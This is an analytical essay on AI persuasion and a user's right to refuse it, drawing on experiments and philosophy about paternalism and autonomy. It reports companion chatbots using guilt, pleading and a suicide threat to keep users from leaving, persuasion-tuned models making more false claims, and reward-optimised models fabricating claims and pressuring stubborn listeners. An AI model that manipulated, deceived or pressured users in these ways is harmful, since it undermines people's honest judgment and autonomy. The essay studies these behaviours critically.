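People who set goals with an AI can end up about as committed to them as people who set goals in writing. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a matched written questionnaire or with no support. The coach, Leon, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis reported their progress. Leon's users made more progress than people without support (d = .33, where d is the difference in standard deviations), but not significantly more than people who filled in the questionnaire (d = .08). Commitment to the goals was similar in all three groups.

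Leon's users did write more specific goals, scoring 2.04 against 0.85 with the questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 4. They also felt more accountable for what they did next (d = .43 compared with the questionnaire).

Several things could explain why this trial didn't find the drop in commitment that Soh and colleagues found. Leon's users were older, had a single session of about 22 minutes, and set three goals each instead of narrowing down to one. Schimpf and colleagues don't report how often Leon repeated a question, so their trial can't show whether repetition explains the different results. Their paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

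Someone who feels accountable to an AI may be more likely to follow through on a goal, but may also find it harder to tell the AI no. Schimpf and colleagues measured follow-through but not difficulty refusing. Nepal and colleagues point to decades of research in which people treat conversational machines somewhat like people, often while denying that they do. Unlike a form, a conversational agent visibly waits for a reply when someone skips a question.

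Two smaller studies of AI-guided reflection had mixed findings about agency, and neither looked at people who had declined it. In *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, a conference poster on 111 Chinese university students, Wen and Ma (2026) report that AI guidance improved people's sense of agency, feeling of authenticity and clarity about their values. Kim and colleagues studied six AI journaling apps and found that too much automation can erode agency.

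### Asking people to stay after they say goodbye

A goodbye is a clearer refusal than "I'm not sure" because it turns down any further conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond to users' goodbyes. People talk to these apps' chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, each following four exchanges and a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now".

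In five of the apps, the researchers coded 37.4% of the replies to farewells as emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, which means a companion app can work without them. Including Flourish lowers the overall figure to 31%. The apps' replies were real, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations, including what the paper's abstract calls "real farewells".

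De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing either one of the manipulative replies or a more neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

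| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

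All five tactics kept people longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages after the hint. People who saw the hint stayed less than a minute and a half longer. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

The hint kept people talking through curiosity rather than enjoyment, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics, while enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they intended to leave, and in 42.8% the person was polite about it. One participant reassured the pleading chatbot that it had "been more than enough". A company would record some of these repeated refusals as engagement.

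One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told everyone to say goodbye, so some participants may not have wanted to leave. Those who tried to leave then saw a pop-up from the study's own software asking whether they were sure. The pop-up appeared in every group, so it can't explain the differences between them.

Companies have little commercial reason to drop the hint. It drew the most messages without making people more inclined to quit the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Pleading and grabbing put people off, so a company that tracked its cancellations might drop only those two.

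Interviews suggest that some AI companions persist for much longer than one reply. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online, so their study can't show how common this is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends that apps let conversations end naturally and let users leave without guilt or emotional pressure.

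A ban on manipulation would cover most of these replies, so the farewell experiments can't show how people are affected when a truthful, good-natured AI asks again. The ban probably wouldn't have covered the career agent, whose second request was usually just another question.

### Persuasion over several turns

Researchers have begun to track honest persuasion turn by turn, though mostly with people who have agreed to take part. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade people of a proposition over four turns and recorded their beliefs at each turn. People's beliefs moved in different ways during these short conversations, which a before-and-after comparison would have hidden. This method could measure how the chance of giving in changes from one request to the next. But the conversations had a fixed length, and the analysis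 covers only the 255 that people completed, so it leaves out anyone who got fed up and left.

Resistance is harder to study in a laboratory because participants need something to defend. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) describes an experiment on reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be limiting your freedom. The researchers assign participants an intention, such as ordering a salty meal against dietary advice, and a chatbot then objects in one of three styles. People probably defend an assigned meal less stubbornly than one they chose, so experiments like this may understate how much a real second request would irritate someone.

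An AI steering someone toward a conclusion may also stop offering reflection. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared language models' default behavior in simulated everyday conversations with their behavior when instructed to persuade. Under those instructions, the models relied even more on supplying information, and techniques that invite users to think for themselves were noticeably absent. If the same holds outside simulations, a person who accepts an offer of reflection from such an AI may mostly get arguments.

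Developers can also train a model to persuade over several turns. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) does this with listeners simulated by language models, probing what the listener believes as the conversation goes on and rewarding the persuading model accordingly. The trained model did better than models that had only received instructions, even with listeners it hadn't met in training. It also learned, without being told to, to diagnose the listener before acting. Nobody knows yet how well this would work on people. If it does work, someone who refuses to hear arguments but keeps answering an AI's friendly questions may be helping it choose its next argument.

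## How persuasive AI has become and whether refusing to listen is reasonable

Refusing to hear an AI's arguments can look closed-minded, particularly if the AI is honest. Whether the refusal is reasonable depends on how well AI systems can argue and on how strongly a good argument indicates that its conclusion is true.

### AI against expert human persuaders

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than expert humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., first released June 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

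In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuading AIs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions to rely on facts and evidence.

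The human experts had good reason to try hard, since the best of them won prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners came through four rounds of competition among 1,154 people. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also got to choose policy issues they expected to argue well. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

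| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift beyond control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 champion debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. None of the 275 individual humans in the first two experiments did as well as the AI average. Among people who began by opposing a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

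Most of the change wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring about a single chat but less so about an assistant that someone uses every day, which can make its case again before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

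Fading also matters less when people act straight away. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more than the control group. People who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6p more, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation, but people had already given the first money away.

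Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk, was paid, and could leave after the second exchange. They didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The woman who wants her grandmother's letters translated knows she is talking to an AI, and she has refused. She might be harder to persuade than the participants were, or she might have refused because she knows she gives in easily. Her decision also affects forty of her evenings, which probably matter more to her than a £1 bonus.

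### Why speed and volume matter

The debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI systems replied in under a second with 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's advantage came from this difference, which let it fit far more factual claims into a conversation.

To see whether the debaters could close the gap, the researchers brought back 43 of them for eight hours of coaching. A tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted someone's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

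The researchers also slowed the AI to a debater's pace, with replies that averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. This version tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants found the restricted AI's arguments weaker and felt they had learned less. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

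This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the restriction changed the speed, length and content of the replies together. It is also not known why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That is sensible with a human opponent, who would struggle to find 37 points for a weak position, but unreliable with an AI, which can find that many for almost any position.

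Limiting the AI's speed would give people more time to think. But even the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so someone could still have good reason not to want the conversation.

### Accuracy when developers tune AI to persuade

Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = .05).

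*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, measured how accuracy changes as AI becomes more persuasive. In the study, 19 language models argued about politics with 76,977 British adults, and AI and human fact-checkers assessed 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling models to concentrate on information made them more persuasive than any other instruction did, but for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it also cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

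The team also tuned models to persuade by training a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then generated at least 12 candidate replies and used the one with the highest predicted effect. In open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

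The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The errors may be a side effect of fitting more claims into a conversation. If so, developers could make a persuasive AI more accurate without making it less persuasive, and a listener couldn't rely on an AI's persuasiveness as a sign that its claims are inaccurate.

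Rewarding a model only for changing minds can make it more deceptive and coercive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small language models rewarded for how far they shifted a listener's belief. Against stubborn listeners on one set of tasks, a model fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The models also became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Training against stubborn listeners produced false information more often than training against neutral ones, so an AI trained this way might give its least accurate information to the people who resist it most.

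As far as outsiders know, companies don't reward ordinary assistants this way. But a company would create a similar incentive if it rewarded an assistant whenever users came to accept the assistant's view of their idealized preferences.

### What a convincing argument proves

Suppose the AI claims that the woman will regret not translating the letters herself. Before she hears its case, she thinks there is a 30% chance that this is true. She then finds the case convincing. How much her confidence should rise depends on how often the AI could have made an equally convincing case for something false.

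| | Ordinary persuader | Very skilled persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Can make a convincing case for true claims | 60% | 95% |
| Can make a convincing case for false claims | 15% | 90% |
| Her belief after a convincing case | 63% | 31% |
| Her belief after an unconvincing case | 17% | 18% |

Of 100 claims that each have a 30% chance of being true, about 30 are true and 70 are false. The ordinary persuader can make a convincing case for 18 of the true ones and 10.5 of the false ones, so 63% of its convincing cases are for true claims. The very skilled persuader argues better for the truth, with convincing cases for 28.5 true claims, but it can also make convincing cases for 63 false ones, so only 31% of its convincing cases are for true claims. A listener who hears one learns almost nothing, because she already knew the claim had a 30% chance of being true. She would learn more if the very skilled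 persuader failed to convince her, but it fails less than 9% of the time.

If the woman could adjust her belief by the right amount, she would raise it from 30% to 31% and lose only time by listening. The danger is that she will believe any claim that is argued convincingly. Suppose she starts out rejecting all 100 claims. If she never listens, she is right about 70 of them. If she listens to the ordinary persuader and believes each convincing case, she is right about 77 or 78. With the very skilled persuader, she is right about only 35 or 36. In this example, she does better by refusing to listen only when the persuader is very skilled and she can't adjust for its skill.

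These percentages are invented, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size wasn't statistically significant, and the standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results. So for the average participant, being persuaded was a poor guide to which side was right.

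Very large changes of mind were a better guide to the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Since most of the theories were false, a shift that large was roughly twice as likely to be towards the truth as away from it.

Developers can also make it harder for an AI to argue for falsehoods. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to argue against them barely changed. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote them even when the researchers gave it permission to invent evidence, but three other leading models usually complied. A listener therefore needs to know which AI she is dealing with, and she can't tell from how well it argues.

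### Hearing an argument without believing it

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a similar attitude to human arguments more than a decade earlier, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). The essay starts with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing valid arguments. Alexander doubts that this skill is always worth having. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them.

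Alexander concluded that in such fields he couldn't tell true arguments from false ones, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true. In the calculation above, this is the case where the two percentages are equal. The name comes from psychology, where "learned helplessness" describes animals that stop trying to escape something unpleasant after learning that nothing they do helps. Alexander likewise stops trying to judge the arguments. If someone insists on making one, he will agree that it sounds right and keep his old view. He limits this policy mainly to unfamiliar fields where arguments are notoriously deceptive, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere.

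Skilled AI persuaders could make refusing to listen reasonable on more subjects. Few people write a brilliant defence of a bad pension plan or a doubtful diet, but an AI can produce one on request.

Alexander's policy is to hear the argument and decline to act on it, whereas a persuasion veto would spare a person from hearing it. The veto is more useful for people who can't reliably do what Alexander does. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against. Across all four experiments combined, excluding models that hadn't followed their instructions, people rated the AI slightly more favourably when it argued against the theories. But when the AI misled people in the first two experiments, the average participant still moved towards the false belief.

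A warning might help people discount what an AI tells them without refusing to listen altogether. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that language models can sound confident while being inaccurate, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade. A more specific version also told people which way the AI would try to persuade them. Such a warning would suit someone who wants the information but distrusts the source, though it wouldn't help someone who doesn't want the conversation.

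### Refusing arguments against what you know

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people sometimes shouldn't engage with an argument at all. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024) sets out the case from his 2018 book in three steps. First, a person can know that something controversial is true even if she can't find a flaw in an argument against it. For example, people know that things move, although most of them can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. Second, people should act on what they know. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be persuaded by it. So someone who knows that an argument's conclusion is false also knows that the argument is misleading, and should disregard it.

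Fantl thinks that being open-minded towards an argument requires being willing to lose confidence in your own view if you spend time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't find the flaw. He thinks people shouldn't be open-minded in this sense towards arguments they know are misleading. They could still engage with a closed mind, perhaps to help the other person, but he warns that admitting their minds are closed will often make the conversation fail, while hiding it deceives the other person. McCormick replies in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that closed-minded engagement can be fruitful without problematic deception.

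This part of Fantl's argument also applies to the AI. If nothing the woman says will change its estimate of what she would want, it is engaging with a closed mind while calling the conversation reflection. Fantl thinks it is rational to be less willing to engage with people who aren't taking you seriously. He compares hiding your closed mind to an estate agent not mentioning that a house's sellers are avowed Nazis, because in both cases the other person might reasonably have acted differently if they had known. By that standard, the AI should at least tell her whether anything she says could change its view.

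Fantl also argues that amateurs can sometimes dismiss an argument more easily than experts can. An amateur should expect to meet false arguments whose flaws she can't find, so an argument she can't fault shouldn't shake her much. An expert has more reason for concern, because she would expect to find the flaw if there were one. The calculation works the same way, since a convincing case means less when the listener would have expected one whether or not the claim was true.

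Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur helps in this way. A review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same doubt with a case in which an amateur and an expert both know something and then meet the same apparently flawless counterargument. On Fantl's view, the expert might lose her knowledge while the amateur keeps his, even though he can see that the expert no longer knows. The reviewer adds that if an amateur is easily fooled by arguments against his view, he may also have been fooled by the arguments that led him to it. Fantl answers that amateurs often have very strong support for their beliefs. For example, most people know that the earth goes round the sun, even though they couldn't out-argue a clever sceptic.

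The woman can use Fantl's argument only for things she knows. She may know that she wants the translation now and doesn't have forty free evenings. She probably doesn't know how she would feel after doing the work. For that question, Alexander's reasoning suits her better, because it requires only that she can't tell good arguments about it from bad ones.

### An honest AI that is wrong

An honest, well-meaning AI can still talk people into a mistake, and one reason is that it may not know enough. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded, with good reasons, to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Similarly, the AI's argument about the letters might be sound given everything the woman has told it, but wrong because of something she hasn't mentioned.

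Training can also make an AI more persuasive without making it more accurate. Suppose a developer wants an AI to reason better about ethics and asks professional philosophers to grade its arguments. The AI will learn to produce arguments that philosophers find persuasive. These may also be correct, but nobody has an answer key to check them against, and formal proofs would help with only some of the questions. The developer could penalize the AI whenever it convinced a grader of something demonstrably false, but this works only where the answer is already known, and the AI might still convince graders of false things where it isn't.

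In 2026 people raised this worry mainly about very large questions, such as what kind of future humanity should aim for, where a single persuasive mistake could become permanent. The woman's question is much smaller, but its answer can't be checked either, because she could end up content whichever she chose. Requiring AI systems to be honest wouldn't solve this problem, because the AI would be honestly mistaken.

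### Which claims the objections cover

Refusing to listen protects false beliefs as well as true ones. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accuses Fantl of permitting "ostrich epistemology", in which people acquire some knowledge and then hide from anything that might threaten it. Fantl accepts that if several historians testified on television that George Washington wasn't the first US president, a viewer would no longer know that he was. The reviewer replies that, by Fantl's principle, the viewer should have changed the channel before the historians spoke.

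Fantl replies that people can misapply a true principle. "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is true, even though someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may kill somebody. This reply defends his principle, but it doesn't help a person tell whether she is misapplying it, because someone who wrongly thinks she knows something can feel as sure as someone who does know it.

The objection to refusing is strongest for factual claims where the evidence clearly favours one side and a mistake could do serious harm, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. AI dialogues have corrected some false factual beliefs, so people who refuse them can miss the chance to have a mistake corrected. The objection is weaker for claims about how someone should spend her evenings, because there may be no false belief to correct.

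Some arguments can also be checked without trusting whoever makes them. A reader can follow a short proof line by line, redo a sum, or look at the letter that supposedly mentions a family house. Checking makes a convincing case informative even when it comes from a very skilled persuader. If checking cut the persuader's success rate with false claims from 90% to 15%, a convincing case would raise the woman's belief from 30% to 73%.

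This covers claims that rest on a few facts or steps that she or someone she trusts can verify, but not predictions about what she will come to value. It also works poorly against many carefully selected facts. Few people will check 37 claims after a conversation, and all 37 could be true while the conclusion is false. When Costello and colleagues looked only at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI still raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

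After a second conversation to correct the AI's false claims, participants believed the theories less than they had at the start. That is encouraging, but another copy of the same model led that conversation. Participants may have recognized the better case or been swayed by whichever case they heard last.

A trustworthy AI's opinion could also count as evidence, whether or not it argues well. People rely on a good doctor's advice without following the biochemistry. The review of Fantl's book suggests that amateurs can safely dismiss clever arguments on public questions by relying on experts in the same way. If a philosopher makes an apparently flawless case that contradictions can be true, a layperson can reasonably ignore it because most expert logicians remain unconvinced. But no experts have studied whether this woman should translate her grandmother's letters, so she has no consensus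 to rely on.

She would therefore have to judge the AI by its record, which people do well only when they find out whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with AI advisers that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, rates that were not statistically distinguishable.

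An AI's testimony therefore deserves most weight on matters where people soon discover its mistakes, such as whether a piece of code runs. The woman could ask a bilingual cousin to check the AI's translations, but she has no comparable way to check its predictions about what she would value after forty evenings of work. She might wrongly trust those predictions because the translations were good.

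Testimony is also quick to hear. Suppose the AI recommends doing the translation to 60% of the people who would regret not doing it, and to 15% of those who wouldn't. The recommendation alone should raise the woman's belief that she would regret not doing it from 30% to 63%, as much as a convincing case from the ordinary persuader would. She can hear that the AI thinks she should do the work herself, give that whatever weight the AI's record deserves, and still refuse to hear the argument.

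## Autonomy arguments for a right to refuse persuasion

A person can reasonably refuse to hear an argument even if nobody has a duty to stop making it. A defender of the veto therefore also needs a moral argument to show that the AI ought to stop when the woman tells it to. Most such arguments appeal to autonomy, a person's authority to make her own decisions and shape her own life. They go against a long tradition of permitting persuasion. Even John Stuart Mill, as Cholbi (2016) notes, ruled out compulsion but allowed people to reason with, persuade and entreat others.

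### When giving reasons is an insult

Paternalism means substituting your judgment for someone else's, usually for her own good, and most people associate it with force or deception. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that someone can act paternalistically while offering only good reasons.

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, recounts Tsai's main example. Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from philosophy PhD programmes. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he shows her income statistics, job-placement data and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He makes his preference plain and isn't open to changing his own mind.

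The argument runs as follows:

1. Giving someone reasons is paternalistic if the speaker does it because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh the evidence, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on her deliberation so that she can't work through the reasons independently.
2. Peter does all of this to Claire.
3. Peter uses only rational persuasion.
4. Therefore, rational persuasion can be paternalistic.

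The woman's AI fits much of this description. A language model may not distrust anyone in the way a father can, but whoever designed it to second-guess refusals made a judgment about its users, and offering reflection right after she answers conveys that judgment. It is less clear that the AI intrudes on her deliberation. Claire still had a month to think, whereas the woman says she has decided. Tsai's argument covers her only if reopening a question she had closed counts as intruding.

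In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) disputes the premise that Peter uses only rational persuasion. In Bondy's view, the case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion, so it can't show that persuasion which meets the ideal is ever paternalistic. This is plausible, since Peter wants Claire to respond to his reasons but won't respond to hers. But Claire has the same complaint against her father whether or not his conduct counts as rational persuasion, and the woman has it against the AI if nothing she says could change its estimate. Bondy's reply would help defend an AI that took her reasons seriously and argued just as well for the ready-made translation.

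Galley objects that some distrust is part of ordinary, respectful persuasion. Anyone who tries to persuade a person must suspect that she has missed something, or there would be no reason to try, and must also trust her to follow the argument. Galley also thinks that Tsai's conditions can be met to different degrees, and that Peter's conduct looks bad because of features that rational persuasion doesn't require. For example, Peter could have waited a week or asked Claire what drew her to philosophy.

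Galley also thinks that declining to persuade someone can be insulting. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but says nothing because he considers her incapable of weighing it. Galley argues that his silence is paternalistic. An AI could insult Rebecca in the same way by giving up on her as a lost cause. But if it stopped because she had vetoed further persuasion, it would be following her instruction, and its silence would imply nothing about her reasoning.

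Tsai's argument depends on the persuader's attitude, so it can't support a veto that requires no reason. Suppose a second AI gives everyone who asks for a translation the same short case for learning the language, without any view about their judgment. The woman might want it to stop just as much, but it hasn't insulted her. Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be wrong, but argues that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will.

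This gives the veto a much simpler basis. If persuading someone against her will wrongs her, then the AI wrongs the woman by continuing after she has said she doesn't want it to persuade her, however good its motives and reasons. Its original offer did not wrong her, because she had not yet refused.

The weak point in the autonomy argument is that people often act against one another's will without wronging anyone. A newspaper, for example, may print a column that the woman wishes nobody had written. Her defender has to explain why her will should settle whether the conversation happens, and can answer that the conversation is about her own evenings and requires her attention.

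### Finding out who one will become

Transformative choices, whose outcomes change the chooser's core values in ways she can't foresee, may deserve more protection than others. *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi, 2022) uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's two criteria for a transformative experience. The experience must teach a person something she could learn only by having it, as tasting a new fruit does, and it must change her core preferences and values. Becoming a parent typically does both.

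Akhlaghi asks when other people may interfere to stop someone making such a choice. Possible answers are when the experience would change her for the worse, when interfering would serve her best interests, or when the choice would fail to maximize her expected utility. He rejects all three because nobody can know beforehand how the experience will turn out for a particular person. Charlie may have loved holding his own baby, but his brother Adam might feel fear and resentment. Even with perfect foresight, it would be unclear whether to count the interests Adam has now or those he would have as a father.

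Akhlaghi's alternative is a right that doesn't depend on how things turn out:

1. By deciding for herself whether to find out who she will become, a person gains some authorship of her own life.
2. This self-authorship is valuable enough to ground a moral right to make transformative choices oneself, which Akhlaghi calls the right to revelatory autonomy.
3. Other people therefore have a duty not to interfere with those choices, unless something outweighs the right.
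4. Rational persuasion can be a form of interference.
5. Therefore, someone who uses only rational persuasion can still violate the right.

Akhlaghi's most surprising premise is that rational persuasion counts as interference, alongside force, coercion and manipulation. He grants that it respects a person's ability to reason, but thinks it can still fail to leave a particular decision to her. Following Tsai, he says this can happen when an argument comes too early in her thinking or too forcefully. It can also happen when the speaker argues as if he were in a privileged position to know what the choice would be like for her.

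Other moral considerations can outweigh the right. If someone wants to go on a killing spree to discover who he would become, the wrongness of killing matters more than his self-discovery. Akhlaghi also thinks people may stop a friend from maiming himself for the same reason, because they have strong reasons to protect him from gratuitous harm. The right is stronger for choices that are more likely to affect a person's core values. It therefore takes much less to justify talking someone out of trying her first cheeseburger than out of going to university.

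This right applies poorly to the case of the letters, because it protects people who choose change and the woman has turned a change down. It would apply more naturally if she had decided to move to her grandmother's village and the AI had tried to talk her out of it. But Akhlaghi's point about privileged knowledge still applies. The AI claims to know how she would feel after forty evenings of translating, but it is in a poor position to know this if the work would change her deeply.

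Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, think Akhlaghi has noticed something important but explained it badly. They agree that interfering with someone's transformative choices, including by rational persuasion, is justified much less often than people usually suppose. But they see no need for a new right and point out that Akhlaghi says little in its favour beyond calling it highly plausible.

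Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald argue that the right covers too much, because it can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices. On Akhlaghi's account, the killer in his own example has a right to discover who he would become by killing, but something else outweighs it. It is more natural to say that he never had such a right. They also argue that the right covers too little, since it would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anybody. The woman's choice about the letters could be one of these.

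They further claim that Akhlaghi's account handles what people can't know in advance no better than its rivals do. This seems partly right. If the strength of the right depends on how likely a choice is to change someone's core values, anyone thinking of interfering has to estimate that likelihood. Akhlaghi could reply that it is easier to predict that fatherhood will change Adam than whether the change will be good for him.

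If Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald are correct, the woman doesn't have to show that translating the letters would transform her. She can appeal to the ordinary reasons for letting people run their own lives, and the AI needs a good justification for trying to persuade her. However, this leaves the AI to judge whether its justification is good enough, whereas a veto would let her decide whether the AI may try to persuade her.

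### Staying who one is

Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a right that fits refusal more closely. He is inclined to accept Akhlaghi's right and adds a counterpart, self-affirmative autonomy, which is the right to affirm who one already is by declining a transformative choice. His argument is roughly this:

1. Someone who has been making her own decisions has partly made herself who she is.
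2. Without this self-authorship, she would only have urges, and no values that she could call her own.
3. She can exercise self-authorship by choosing to stay as she is, as well as by choosing to change.
4. Therefore, she has a right to decline transformative experiences.

Silver gives the example of Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student who has enough credits to start university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by making him skip his last year of school, even if university was the smarter decision and would make him happier. He also thinks it is wrong for someone who takes a job in a very different culture to expect their spouse to come too, and that the wrong is greater the more the move would change the spouse's life.

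If Silver is right, the woman is entitled to decline a transformation even if the AI predicts that she would be glad of it afterwards, and even if she would be better off. She also doesn't have to prove that her present life is good, because her right rests on her having shaped that life, whatever its value.

It is less clear that this right protects her from arguments. Silver says that by compulsion he means only what Akhlaghi means by interference, which would include rational persuasion. But his examples involve demands, expectations and parents who overrule their children. He even suggests that accepting a job that affects a partner's life may be fine after a discussion, so he evidently doesn't object to all talk about change. Repetition may turn an argument into a demand, however. Duncan (2025), in *I Thought We Were Friends!*, observes that a pattern of nagging can become like a demand.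 If so, an AI might violate Silver's right if it keeps asking, though not if it makes its case only once.

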